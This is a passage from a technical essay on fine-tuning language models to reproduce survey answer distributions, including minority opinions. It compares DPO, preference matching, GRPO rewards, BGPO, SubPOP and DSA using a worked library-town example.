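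They looked for it in two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by sampling two replies to each prompt. Under the reference model, one reply was often almost infinitely more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is the cause, since each additional token (a word or part of one) lowers a reply's probability. Twenty extra tokens, each with a probability of one half, make a reply about a million times less likely. Length has no effect when the answers are single letters, but the reference model may still give one letter a higher probability.

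Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because training is still moving toward a biased solution. Replacing the penalty with another distance measure in the same mathematical family doesn't help.

### Entropy with a weight of one

Xiao and colleagues then worked out which penalty would make the model match an exact reward. Their method, preference matching, drops the reference model and maximizes

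Σ_i q_i · r_i − Σ_i q_i · log q_i.

The second part, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the model's answers. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer and highest if all answers are equally likely. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the maximum is where a small increase in any q_i would have the same effect:

r_i − log q_i − 1 = constant.

Solving for q_i gives exp(r_i) divided by the sum of exp(r_k) over all answers. With r_i = log p_i, this is exactly p_i.

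In the library town, a model that always answers A has an expected reward of log 0.6, or −0.51, and no entropy, so its total is −0.51. If it splits its answers 90/9/1, the expected reward falls to −0.59 but the entropy rises to 0.36, for a total of −0.23. At 60/30/10, the expected reward is −0.90 and the entropy is 0.90, so the total is zero, the highest possible.

To keep the shares, the entropy term must have a weight of exactly 1. At a weight of 0.1, the model ends at p^10, as it does with beta at 0.1 and an even reference model. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty based only on the prompt and the answer's probability keeps the shares, apart from additions that leave the optimum unchanged. The reward must also be the logarithm of the share. If it were the share itself (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), the model would end at about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, which overstates the minority answers.

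### Fractional labels for the pairs

When the answers are fixed options, a program can calculate log p directly from the survey. For written replies, a reward model has to learn log p from pairs, which can be labeled precisely with fractions. The label gives option i a weight of s = p_i/(p_i + p_j) and option j the rest, instead of marking one response as chosen. In the library data, A gets two thirds of the A–B pair and six sevenths of the A–C pair, and B gets three quarters of the B–C pair. The loss weights "i over j" by s and "j over i" by 1 − s, like the average over opposing pairs in DPO. It is lowest when r_i − r_j equals log(p_i/p_j), so the learned reward is log p plus a constant. Xiao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ordinary comparisons, which is that the loss is lowest at the true reward if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

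Three fractional pairs thus represent exactly the shares that hundreds of randomly drawn pairs only approximate. An answer that nobody in the sample gave is still a problem, because its label is 0 in every pair and so the loss has no finite minimum.

Fractional labels do not fix DPO's dependence on beta and the reference model, so they too return the shares with beta at 1 and an even reference model. For any other combination, the weight for option i has to be

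s = σ( beta · [log(p_i/ref_i) − log(p_j/ref_j)] ).

If the reference model is at 90/9/1 and beta is 0.1, A needs a weight of 46% against B and 43% against C, even though it is the town's most popular answer. Fractional labels represent such small differences exactly, without the sampling error of randomly drawn pairs. But a beta of 0.1 still multiplies any error in fitting the labels by ten on the logarithmic scale. These results come from calculation, not from an experiment on survey data.

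### Preference matching in written text

Preference matching produced gibberish when applied directly to text. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is from one token to the next, and lower values usually mean more natural text. Llama-2-7B did better, at 7.15 compared with 5.48 after standard RLHF, but one of its outputs repeated the word "thank" over and over.

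The cause is probably the large number of possible replies. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. Choosing among them at random has an entropy of 108, while the rewards for the most and least popular answers in the library town differ by only 1.8. Unless the reward model scores nonsense very low, the model gains more from writing nonsense than from giving the right opinion.

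Xiao and colleagues therefore limited the entropy term to replies that the reference model finds plausible. In this conditional version, a reply is scored with

- r − log q, if its probability under the reference model is at least a threshold alpha;
- r − log(q/ref), if it is below alpha.

The second line is the usual penalty with beta at 1. The model still matches the reward exactly among replies above the threshold, but a minority opinion below it isn't protected. Suppose the reference model answers the library question 80/15/5 and alpha is 0.1. The conditional method ends at 66/33/0.6, while standard RLHF with beta at 1 ends at 91/8/0.9. B recovers, but C ends up rarer than under the standard method because the conditional method treats its low starting probability as a sign of nonsense.

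The experiments used a public dataset of human preferences between assistant replies, with 112,000 training examples. For each test prompt, Xiao and colleagues sampled two replies and compared the trained model's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's preference. Their measure, preference matching divergence, is zero if the probabilities match the preference. The table shows results for standard RLHF and for the best of three thresholds (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5).

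| Model | Beta | Standard RLHF | Conditional preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The conditional method did better every time but was still far from a match. A model would score 1.57 if it were certain of a reply the reward model preferred only 21% of the time.

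The paper reports improvements of 29% for Llama, with beta at 1 as the theory requires, and 41% for OPT, with beta at 0.1. With beta at 1, OPT improved by about 24%. The experiments divided the reward by beta before training, so a beta of 0.1 makes the target reward ten times as large. In the library town, a model that matched this target perfectly would answer A 99.9% of the time. Xiao and colleagues defend the scaling as a possible correction for a badly calibrated reward model, but that defence doesn't apply to a survey, where the shares are known.

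Other measurements also make the gain hard to interpret. With beta at 1 and the best threshold, Llama's replies grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average, and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. If most replies reached a length limit, that alone could have made the two probabilities in each pair more similar. The thresholds are too high for whole replies, which almost never have a probability of 0.1, so the training presumably applied them to single tokens, whereas the proof concerns whole replies. The theory is sound for fixed survey options, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether minority opinions survive in conversation.

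### Rewarding popular answers

A more obvious reward is an answer's popularity. Ziaei tried this on Qwen 3.5 9B using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This form of reinforcement learning samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The reward for each answer was its share among respondents in the same country divided by the share of the most popular answer. In the library town, the rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and about 0.17 for C.

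This reward is highest when the model never gives a minority answer. The expected reward is

Σ_i q_i · p_i / p_max,

where p_max is the modal answer's share. It is a weighted average of the individual rewards, so putting all the weight on the highest one maximizes it. A model that answers 60/30/10 earns (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01)/0.6, or 0.77. One that always answers A earns 1.

GRPO pushes even a perfectly calibrated model away from the survey shares. Suppose its eight sampled answers are five A, two B and one C, with an average reward of 0.77. A's reward is above that average and the rewards for B and C are below it, so the update makes A more likely and B and C less likely. This continues until all eight answers are A and receive equal rewards, which produce no further change.

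Ziaei's run also included the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, with beta at 0.04. By the general formula, a model trained from a reference that gives every answer equally often would still end up giving A about 270,000 times as often as B. A larger beta would slow the collapse, but no single value would reproduce all three shares, because the right ratio between A and B requires a beta of 0.72 and the right ratio between B and C requires 0.30.

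The results were much as the calculation predicts. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, and the Wasserstein-1 distance fell from 1.01 to 0.84, but dispersion retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21, compared with 0.62 after DPO on the same model. On the question about the importance of family, the model's answers lost all their spread.

The loss is larger partly because the popularity reward depends only on the country and the question. The prompt describes an individual respondent, but the highest-scoring answer is the same for everybody in the country. In the library town, this reward would teach the model to ignore age, although "never" is several times more common among young residents. As in the DPO runs, Ziaei scored only the most likely answers, which may hide some variety.

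### The exact-match reward

In another run, Ziaei rewarded the model for reproducing the individual respondent's answer. An exact match earned 1, a wrong answer lost points in proportion to its distance from the respondent's answer on the scale, and an unreadable answer earned −1. Accuracy (38.6%) and dispersion retention (0.70) were almost unchanged.

Individual rewards are noisy because people with identical descriptions give different answers. Ziaei concludes that the reward provides no stable direction, but the average reward does have a direction. Against a random resident of the library town, A earns 0.35 on average, B −0.05 and C −0.65. Without the partial penalties, the expected exact-match reward equals the expected popularity reward, apart from the division by p_max. The popularity reward mainly removes the noise and the information about the individual. Ziaei also used batches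 of 128 for the popularity run and 16 for the exact-match run, which could account for part of the difference.

Later evidence suggests that the exact-match reward is no safer. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) prove that this reward favours the most common answer. They also trained two smaller Qwen 3.5 models with it. On OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew's US surveys, the 4B model's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers rose from 0.060 to 0.182. Ziaei's model probably kept the spread of its answers because it learned very little from the reward.

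### Scoring the whole distribution

These rewards fail because they score one answer at a time, and a single answer can't show whether the model gives minority answers often enough. An alternative is to have the model state a percentage for every option and score the full set. Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models*, used GRPO with a reward of

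1 − JS(q, p),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the stated percentages and the country's shares. In the library town, stating 60/30/10 earns 1, 90/9/1 earns 0.90 and 100/0/0 earns 0.76. The maximum is now in the right place. Moving the whole share of "never" to "every Sunday" costs only 0.05, however, so a model can drop a small minority and still score well.

The reward must compare the model's stated percentages with the group's shares, not with one respondent at a time. If each resident's answer counted as a distribution with 100% on one option, the average reward in the town would be highest at about 76/23/0.7 instead of at the town's actual shares. The minority would nearly disappear again, even though the model was stating a full distribution.

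Evi-DA, a method by Pham and colleagues, first searches for up to ten related World Values Survey questions and gives the model their results for the country. The model then describes what kind of person would choose each option of the new question by rating eight cultural values, such as support for equality, as low, medium or high. Finally, it predicts the percentage of people who would choose each option. The total reward also includes points for correct value ratings and readable output.

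Pham and colleagues tested six models on 2,203 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and on 200 newer questions about subjects missing from the training data, such as music and technology. The table shows the full method's divergence from the survey before and after GRPO, where lower is better.

| Model | GlobalOpinionQA, before | After | New subjects, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
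| Qwen3-14B | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Ministral-14B | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The reward usually helped, but three of the six models got worse on one of the tests. Pham and colleagues attribute the two failures on new subjects to weaker reasoning. On average, GRPO lowered the divergence on new subjects only from 0.24 to 0.23, while removing the retrieved survey results raised it to 0.44. Most of the method's advantage therefore comes from showing the model real survey data. The paper's headline improvement of 44% compares the complete method with reading probabilities from an untrained model, so it is weak evidence of the reward's effect.

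Qwen3-32B, which gained the most on new subjects, also improved in all five countries that the paper reports separately. The divergence fell from 0.23 to 0.12 for the United States and from 0.43 to 0.31 for Vietnam. The gap between the two countries barely narrowed, from 0.20 to 0.19, although Pham and colleagues describe the trained model as much less biased towards Western countries. The figures don't show whether the remaining errors fall mainly on minority answers.

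A model trained this way predicts the percentage of people who hold each opinion. It may correctly predict that 10% of the town opposes Sunday opening and still never express that view when prompted for its own answer. To simulate residents, a program has to draw answers at random according to the predicted percentages.

### Rewards for separate beliefs

Li and colleagues developed a method that scores a stated distribution against individual answers without favouring the modal one. It builds on the log score, which is the loss of supervised fine-tuning with the sign reversed. Its average over the group,

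Σ_i p_i · log q_i,

is therefore highest when q equals p. The order of the two quantities matters. Rewarding the model's own sampled answers with log p, and no entropy term, gives Σ_i q_i · log p_i, which is highest when the model always gives the modal answer. With the log score, people supply the answers and the model supplies the probabilities, so missing a minority answer is costly. In the town, stating 60/30/10 earns −0.90 on average and 90/9/1 earns −1.25.

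The log score can't distinguish a town where 10% firmly oppose Sunday opening from one where everyone is slightly inclined to oppose it. Li and colleagues' method, Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization (BGPO), therefore has the model list up to four beliefs, estimate how common each is and which groups hold it, and predict how people who hold it would answer. The overall prediction is the average of these predictions, weighted by each belief's estimated share.

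Suppose the model proposes that 80% of the town sees the library as a weekend meeting place, with answers splitting 72.5/25/2.5, and that 20% thinks staff should have Sundays off, with answers splitting 10/50/40. The last figure in each split is the percentage who answer "never". Combined, the two groups give 60/30/10. When a resident in the training data said "never", Bayes' rule assigns 80% of that answer to the second belief, because that group contributes 8 of the 10 percentage points for "never". The predictions for each belief then receive a log score on the answers assigned to it. This way, the predictions for a rare belief can be learned from the people who hold it instead of from an average of everyone.

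The whole list receives a log score for predicting people's answers and their group labels, such as political party, minus a small penalty for each belief. A model may never produce a rare belief on its own, so during training it also writes lists after seeing four real answers. There is a 34% chance that at least one of four residents said "never". Training favours a list written this way only if it predicts four other people's answers well. BGPO also omits the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, because that penalty would pull the lists back towards a single pooled opinion.

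The next table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence for all respondents together, on test questions the models had not seen in training. PRDO is an earlier method that rewards the log score of a single distribution.

| Training | OpinionQA, 2B | OpinionQA, 4B | GlobalOpinionQA, 2B | GlobalOpinionQA, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.087 |
| GRPO with exact match | 0.104 | 0.182 | 0.124 | 0.225 |
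| PRDO | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.049 |
| GDPO | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.049 |
| BGPO | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.031 |

The comparison between exact match and PRDO is the most informative, because both learn from individual answers and differ mainly in the scoring rule. Exact match moved every model away from the survey, while PRDO moved every model closer. GDPO, Yao and colleagues' method in which the model states a belief before replying, performs about as well as PRDO on these newer models. BGPO does best throughout, but it generates about three times as much text per question during training as the other reinforcement learning methods.

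It also had the lowest error for the worst-predicted political party or country. But predictions can match a party well on average and still miss its dissenters. A synthetic test by Li and colleagues measures more directly whether a minority is lost. They created raters who choose an object in an image by one of four rules, with only 10% following the rarest. BGPO predicted this group's choices with a divergence of 0.018, compared with 0.116 without the lists written after seeing real answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the raters' group labels, which matched their rules only 70% of the time, had a divergence of 0.361. Real opinions are less regular than four fixed rules, so BGPO is unlikely to recover minority views as accurately on a survey.

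BGPO can also produce a minority that is absent from the human ratings. For a painting of a ruined city, it gave a 37% share to a belief whose holders would mostly feel sad, but none of the painting's raters chose sadness.

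## Training on the shares directly

A log score can compare people's answers with the percentages a model states or with the probabilities it gives to the answer options. Scoring the probabilities allows training without preference pairs, sampled answers or rewards. The prompt contains a question and the name of a group, and each update moves the model's probabilities towards that group's shares.

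### SubPOP and the forward KL divergence

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset built for this kind of training. Of its 3,362 multiple-choice questions, 3,229 are for training and come from 53 surveys of Pew's American Trends Panel. The other 133 are for testing and come from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. The dataset pairs the questions with the answer shares of 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, Republicans and people who did not finish high school. This gives about 70,000 sets of shares, each for one group on one question. The training shares include Pew's survey weights.

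The prompt names the group and lists the options. The model's probabilities for the option letters, rescaled to sum to 1, serve as its predicted shares. For one pairing, the loss is

Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i),

where p_i is the group's share for option i and q_i is the model's probability. This is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human shares to the model, which GDPO also uses to calibrate beliefs.

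The loss has no upper limit because q_i is in the denominator. As the model's probability for an answer that people gave approaches zero, p_i/q_i and its logarithm grow without bound. In the library town, cutting the model's probability of "never" (C) from 10% to 1% adds 0.23 to C's term, and every further tenfold cut adds another 0.23. The terms for A and B can offset only a limited amount of this increase, since neither probability can rise above 1.

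The slope of the loss determines how strongly it protects C. A small training step changes each option's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, in proportion to p_i − q_i, the survey share minus the model's probability. If the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the difference is −0.30 for A, +0.21 for B and +0.09 for C. If C's probability falls further, the upward push on its score approaches 0.10 and stays there until C recovers. For an answer with a 1% share, the push never exceeds 0.01, so very rare opinions get only weak protection even though the loss has no upper limit.

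Suh and colleagues also tried the Wasserstein-1 distance as the training loss. On validation questions, it led to about the same Wasserstein distance as the KL loss but a higher KL divergence. Moving all of C's probability to B raises the Wasserstein distance by only 0.1 but makes the KL divergence infinite. The KL loss is therefore the safer choice for minority answers, and it also works for questions whose options have no order.

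### New questions, surveys and groups

The main test used about 500 OpinionQA questions, which come from other Pew surveys, and the GSS questions. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and those of the 22 groups. "Before" means the model before this training, with the same prompt.

| Model | OpinionQA, before | After | GSS, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
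| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Giving every option the same probability gives a distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the GSS, and the smallest untrained model did barely better. Resampling the human respondents gives 0.031 and 0.033, about the lowest distances a model could be expected to reach. Training reduced the distance by 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and by 38% to 42% on the GSS. The paper's headline figure of up to 46% is higher than these averages support. The GSS gains are more impressive because its organisers word questions and sample respondents differently from Pew.

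The training also helped with groups the model had never seen. For each group, Suh and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained Llama-2-7B and the resampled humans the training had closed. The average was 47% for the 22 training groups and 43% for 23 others. The others included four age groups, even though no training prompt mentioned age. The weakest result, 28%, was for people whose race Pew records as "other", a label that gives little information about what its members have in common.

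Models that already have assistant training can start much further from the survey shares. The chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than uniform guessing, because it put most of its probability on a single letter such as "A". After training on the shares, it scored 0.109, almost the same as the version without assistant training. On the GSS, the less familiar survey, it scored 0.148 compared with 0.121 for the version without assistant training, so training on the shares did not fully undo the effect of assistant training there.

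### Individual answers have the same optimum

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning never shows the model a percentage, but its loss, averaged over a group's individual answers, is

−Σ_i p_i · log q_i = Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i) − Σ_i p_i · log p_i.

The first term on the right is the forward KL divergence. The second depends only on the people and is 0.90 for the town. Both losses are therefore lowest when the model's shares are 60/30/10, and they have the same average gradient if the answers and the survey shares come from the same respondents.

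An experiment by Suh and colleagues is consistent with the algebra. They replaced each group's shares with copies of the question, each paired with one answer, so that the answers appeared in proportion to the shares. Llama-2-7B reached a distance of 0.110 on OpinionQA with 50 copies and 0.107 with 100, compared with 0.106 when trained on the shares themselves. Part of the small difference may come from rounding, since with 50 copies an answer with a share below 1% gets no copy. Training on only the most common answer gave 0.163, which improved on the untrained model by only 15% as much as training on the shares did.

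Training on individual answers and training on shares treat small groups differently. Suppose a survey of 1,000 residents includes 200 people under 35. Individual answers provide four times as many training examples from the older residents, so when the network can't fit both groups perfectly, it fits the older group more closely. Training on shares uses one row for each group and weights the rows equally. This represents younger residents more fairly, but it also gives a share from 200 people as much weight as a more reliable one from 800. Multiplying each row's loss by its number of respondents would restore the weighting of individual answers exactly.

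A second difference arises when only published shares are available. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) had already turned survey answers into shares for each group and question, and used them to train a separate module that predicts a new group's shares from a few examples. For their fine-tuning baseline, however, they drew artificial individual answers from those shares. Drawing answers this way adds sampling error to the survey's own, and training on the shares directly avoids that added error.

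### Shares from twenty people

Neither method can recover an answer missing from the survey itself. If shift workers' views divide 60/30/10 and a pollster interviews 20 of them, there is a 12% chance that none gives the 10% answer, "never". The target for that answer is then zero, and a model that matches the target perfectly will not produce it. When the sample contains a rare answer, one or two people may determine its share.

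The shares for small groups in SubPOP are noisy. Muslims made up 0.7% of respondents in one Pew survey and Hindus 0.9%. Resampling the Muslim respondents changed their shares by an average distance of 0.089, compared with 0.012 for white respondents. After training, Llama-2-7B's distance from the survey shares was 0.159 for Muslims and 0.097 for white respondents, and part of that difference must come from noise in the survey shares.

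Training only on large groups is one answer, but it can hide large errors about the smaller groups within them. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model reverses the two shares. The overall share is still exactly 50%, so the error is visible only when the groups are checked separately.

They suggest partial pooling instead, in which a small group's shares are combined with those of a larger population. Suppose the 20 shift workers' shares count as 20 respondents and the town's shares as another 20. If no shift worker said "never", the target for C becomes 5% instead of zero. But pooling also shrinks real differences. If eight of the 20 had said "never", their 40% would become 25%. Pooling distorts the target most for small groups with unusual opinions, whose raw shares are also the least certain.

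### What a small divergence guarantees

Skobelev and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning on individual answers and asked whether it makes models less diverse than people. They proved a bound on the collision gap, the difference between how often two model answers agree and how often two human answers agree:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

C(p) and C(q) are the probabilities of agreement for people and for the model, and KL(p‖q) is the forward KL divergence.

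The proof treats agreement between two answers as an event. The probability of an event can't differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. The divergence for two independent answers is twice the divergence for one, so the factor of two cancels the half and the bound is the square root of the KL divergence for one answer.

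Take the town's 60/30/10 and a model that answers 90/8/2. The divergence is

0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.08) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.02) ≈ 0.31.

Two residents agree with probability 0.46, and two of the model's answers agree with probability 0.82. The gap is 0.36, which is within the bound of 0.56, and the collision ratio is 1.78. The bound is of little use here, since 0.46 plus 0.56 is more than 1, the highest possible probability. To guarantee a ratio within 10% of 1 in the town, the divergence would have to be below about 0.002.

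The guarantee also holds in only one direction, so a small collision gap doesn't imply a small divergence. For example, a model with the town's shares reversed has a collision gap of zero, but its divergence is 0.90.

For minority answers, the divergence gives a more useful guarantee than the one about collisions. Merging A and B into a single option can't increase the divergence, so the divergence on C ("never") against everything else is at most the total. If 10% of people choose C and the total is 0.045, the model must give C at least about 3.3%. If the total is 0.012, the minimum is about 6%.

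Skobelev and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning on too little data can cause collapse even though the loss doesn't favor it. Suppose two training runs on small samples of the town end at 70/20/10 and 50/40/10. Their average, 60/30/10, matches the town exactly. But two answers from the same run agree with probability 0.54 in the first run and 0.42 in the second, for an average of 0.48, compared with 0.46 under the town's true shares. Random error between runs always raises average agreement, while systematic error can raise or lower it. A model that has learned little will give more diverse answers than people if its initial shares were too even, and less diverse answers if they favored the popular answers too heavily.

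More data can remove both kinds of error under this loss, but not the error that comes from training towards the wrong target. Skobelev and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss preference training. For example, when a model is trained with DPO on proportional pairs at a low beta, adding more pairs only makes it reach the wrong shares more reliably.

### Four models on three surveys

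The survey experiment used two Gemma models from Google and two Qwen 3.5 models from Alibaba, all instruction-tuned, with two to four billion parameters each. The data came from the GSS, the American National Election Studies (ANES) and the World Values Survey. Each training example was one respondent's answer to one question, with a prompt that described the respondent's demographic group. Skobelev and colleagues calculated the collision ratio for each of the more than 34,000 combinations of question and group that had at least 60 respondents.

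Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already between 0.99 and 1.10. A small amount of training made that model worse, and its median ratio on the GSS rose to 2.22 before coming back down. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. With the full data of millions of examples, it was between 0.99 and 1.02.

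The GSS experiment had 376 questions, so three thousand examples gave each question only about eight, spread over hundreds of demographic groups. No model could have learned each group's shares from so few. It more likely learned how divided people tend to be on survey questions in general, which is enough to correct the collision ratio but not to predict which groups give which answers. Fitting the actual shares took much more data. With the full data, the median total variation distance fell from a range of 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11.

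The median divergence also ended between 0.012 and 0.045. By the calculation above, an answer chosen by 10% of respondents would then typically keep a share of at least 3% to 6%, and probably more, because the calculation assumes that the whole divergence falls on that answer. The measured collision gaps had medians of 0.02 to 0.03, well below the bound of about 0.11 to 0.21.

These are strong results for reproducing a survey that has already taken place. They are weaker evidence that the models can predict a new one, because the test questions also appeared in training and the human reference included the training respondents. On respondents the models had never seen, the median ratios were still between 1.01 and 1.08. This shows that the models had not simply memorised individuals, but the questions were the same as in training.

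### Learning the differences between groups

If training only reproduces a sample, a researcher might as well use the sample. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) therefore include the sample's own shares among the methods they compare in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They reason that a model may be unable to estimate how many people like sports cars but able to predict that younger people like them more than middle-aged people do. If such a difference holds across many groups, data from the large groups can help to estimate shares in the small ones.

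Distribution Shift Alignment (DSA) begins with ordinary training on each group's shares. A second stage compares pairs of groups that differ in one characteristic, such as age, by ordering each group's answers along the scale and matching them at the same percentiles. In the library example, older residents divide 64/30/6 and residents under 35 divide 44/30/26. At the 20th percentile, both answer A. At the 50th, the older resident answers A and the younger one B, and at the 80th, the older resident answers B and the younger one C.

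DSA estimates this shift from all pairs of groups that differ in the same way, such as young and old women or young and old graduates. It then applies the shift to the model's prediction for the larger group in a pair and uses the result as a training target for the smaller one. Only the smaller group's prediction changes. A group of 15 young graduates gets a target that draws on other groups' answers as well as its own. DSA leaves out pairs in which either group has fewer than ten respondents, so the smallest groups benefit only indirectly.

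Huang and colleagues drew between 1,000 and 4,000 respondents from each of five large surveys in Europe, China and worldwide. They trained on 20 questions per survey and compared the predictions with the full data. The table shows the Wasserstein distance from the full data, averaged over the surveys. The samples themselves had an average distance of 0.135.

| Model | Training on shares only | DSA |
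|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.121 | 0.106 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.119 | 0.103 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.139 | 0.113 |

Training on the shares alone did slightly better than the sample with the Qwen models and slightly worse with Llama. DSA beat the sample with all three models. It also beat the sample in 94% to 99% of demographic groups, depending on the survey, compared with 48% to 63% for share training. Huang and colleagues estimate that a researcher using DSA needs 53% to 69% less interview data to reach similar accuracy. DSA's advantage shrinks when the sample is large, because the sample's shares are already accurate.

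The method assumes that a characteristic shifts opinion in much the same way regardless of a person's other characteristics. When this is wrong, the method can miss the opinion of a local minority. If Sunday opening bothers young parents but not other young people, the pooled effect of age understates opposition among the parents and overstates it among the rest. Huang and colleagues found that DSA still worked when background characteristics were correlated, but correlation is a milder problem than an opinion that exists only in one combination of them. DSA's advantage over share training was also smaller in countries that were not in the training data than on new questions. With Qwen3-4B, the distance fell from 0.073 to 0.058 on new questions and from 0.076 to 0.067 in new countries.

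The loss itself is another reason for caution about rare answers. Huang and colleagues take the KL divergence from the model to the data, Σ_i q_i · log(q_i/p_i). In this form, a model that never gives answer C ("never") and splits its answers two to one between A and B has a loss of only 0.11. The push to raise C also weakens as the model's share for C shrinks. When the model's split is 90/9/1, the push is 0.025, compared with 0.09 for the forward divergence, and when C is down to 0.01%, it is below 0.001. DSA's overall distances are good, but they are averages and can't show whether the model still gives the rarest answers. Running the same two stages with the forward divergence would be a simple way to find out.

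### How far the training carries over

SubPOP's gains on new questions do not appear in every study. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on countries' answer shares for 730 GlobalOpinionQA questions and tested them on 1,191 others. They used an earlier version of share training, by Cao and colleagues, that applies a KL loss to the first word of the answer.

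| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Training on shares | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

The numbers are Jensen–Shannon distances. Training on shares gave the best result in the table with Mistral, but with Qwen2.5-7B it did worse than no training. The third method uses no opinion data. It has a model write several points of view for each demographic group in a country, predicts an answer distribution for each and averages them. With three of the four models, this came closer to the real shares than training on thousands of them did.

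The reason the results vary so much is unclear. Wu and colleagues read the models' probabilities at a temperature of 0.1. If they did this for the fine-tuned models too, even perfectly calibrated predictions would have looked collapsed toward the most likely answer, though Mistral's 0.217 makes this unlikely to explain all four results. The training set also had far fewer questions than SubPOP, and all four models had been instruction-tuned, whereas Suh and colleagues deliberately started from models that had not. Until someone tests these differences separately, developers should check each trained model on questions it has not seen rather than assume that SubPOP's gains will transfer.

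Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B on the survey shares for Pew questions about one topic and tested it on seven others, repeating this for each of the eight topics. Predictions for the other topic improved in nearly every combination. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on technology companies helped with questions about online dating and social media. The topics overlap, so a model can partly learn one from another.

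The same training made the model do worse on a general-knowledge test with one right answer per question. It was correct less often in almost all the subjects shown, and its probabilities were more spread out. Jo suspects that training the model to divide probability among the letters A, B, C and D made it less sure of those letters when a question did have a right answer. If so, teaching a model to preserve disagreement directly harms its performance on such questions, although the evidence comes from one very small model.

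A more basic objection is that people rarely talk to a model in option letters. Jo sampled 100 free-form replies to each of eight prompts, including questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no noticeable difference between the model trained on survey shares and the original. Jo looked for general trends and did not count opinions, so could have missed small shifts. But nothing suggests that a model that learned to give "oppose" a probability of 30% also began to argue against the death penalty in 30% of its replies.

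The collision bound applies to any kind of response, but it is little help here because the divergence of a text is the sum of the divergences of its tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 100-token reply has a total divergence of 1, and the bound then allows any collision gap.

Training on the text itself is more promising. Skobelev and colleagues repeated their experiment with programs that people had written to solve the same problems, and measured how similar the programs were in structure. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models' programs varied more than the human ones, and the two Gemma models' programs varied less. After fine-tuning, all four models were closer to the human level, with median ratios between 0.92 and 1.00. Programs are long texts, so length alone doesn't rule out calibrated diversity, but structural variety in code is very different from variety of opinion.

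Jo also trained a model on short open answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people are asked, for example, to name something people read besides books. The loss trained the model to match the answer shares token by token. On new questions, the average total variation distance fell by only 0.07, to 0.67, and for a fifth of these questions the model still produced none of the answers people gave. It also became worse at other writing. About a third of its short stories broke off early, and its jokes stopped before the punchline.

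For the library town, a safer approach is to leave the reply text out of the training on shares. As in GDPO, the model would draw an answer from its calibrated probabilities and then write a reply supporting it.

### Whether a model should answer in proportion

Suppose training on the shares works perfectly, and the town puts the model on its website as an assistant. When residents ask how often the library should open on Sundays, the assistant says "never" 10% of the time, and two residents who ask get different answers 54% of the time. Each of them is in effect getting the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour, which they didn't ask for. This is a bad way to answer individual users, and better calibration would not fix it.

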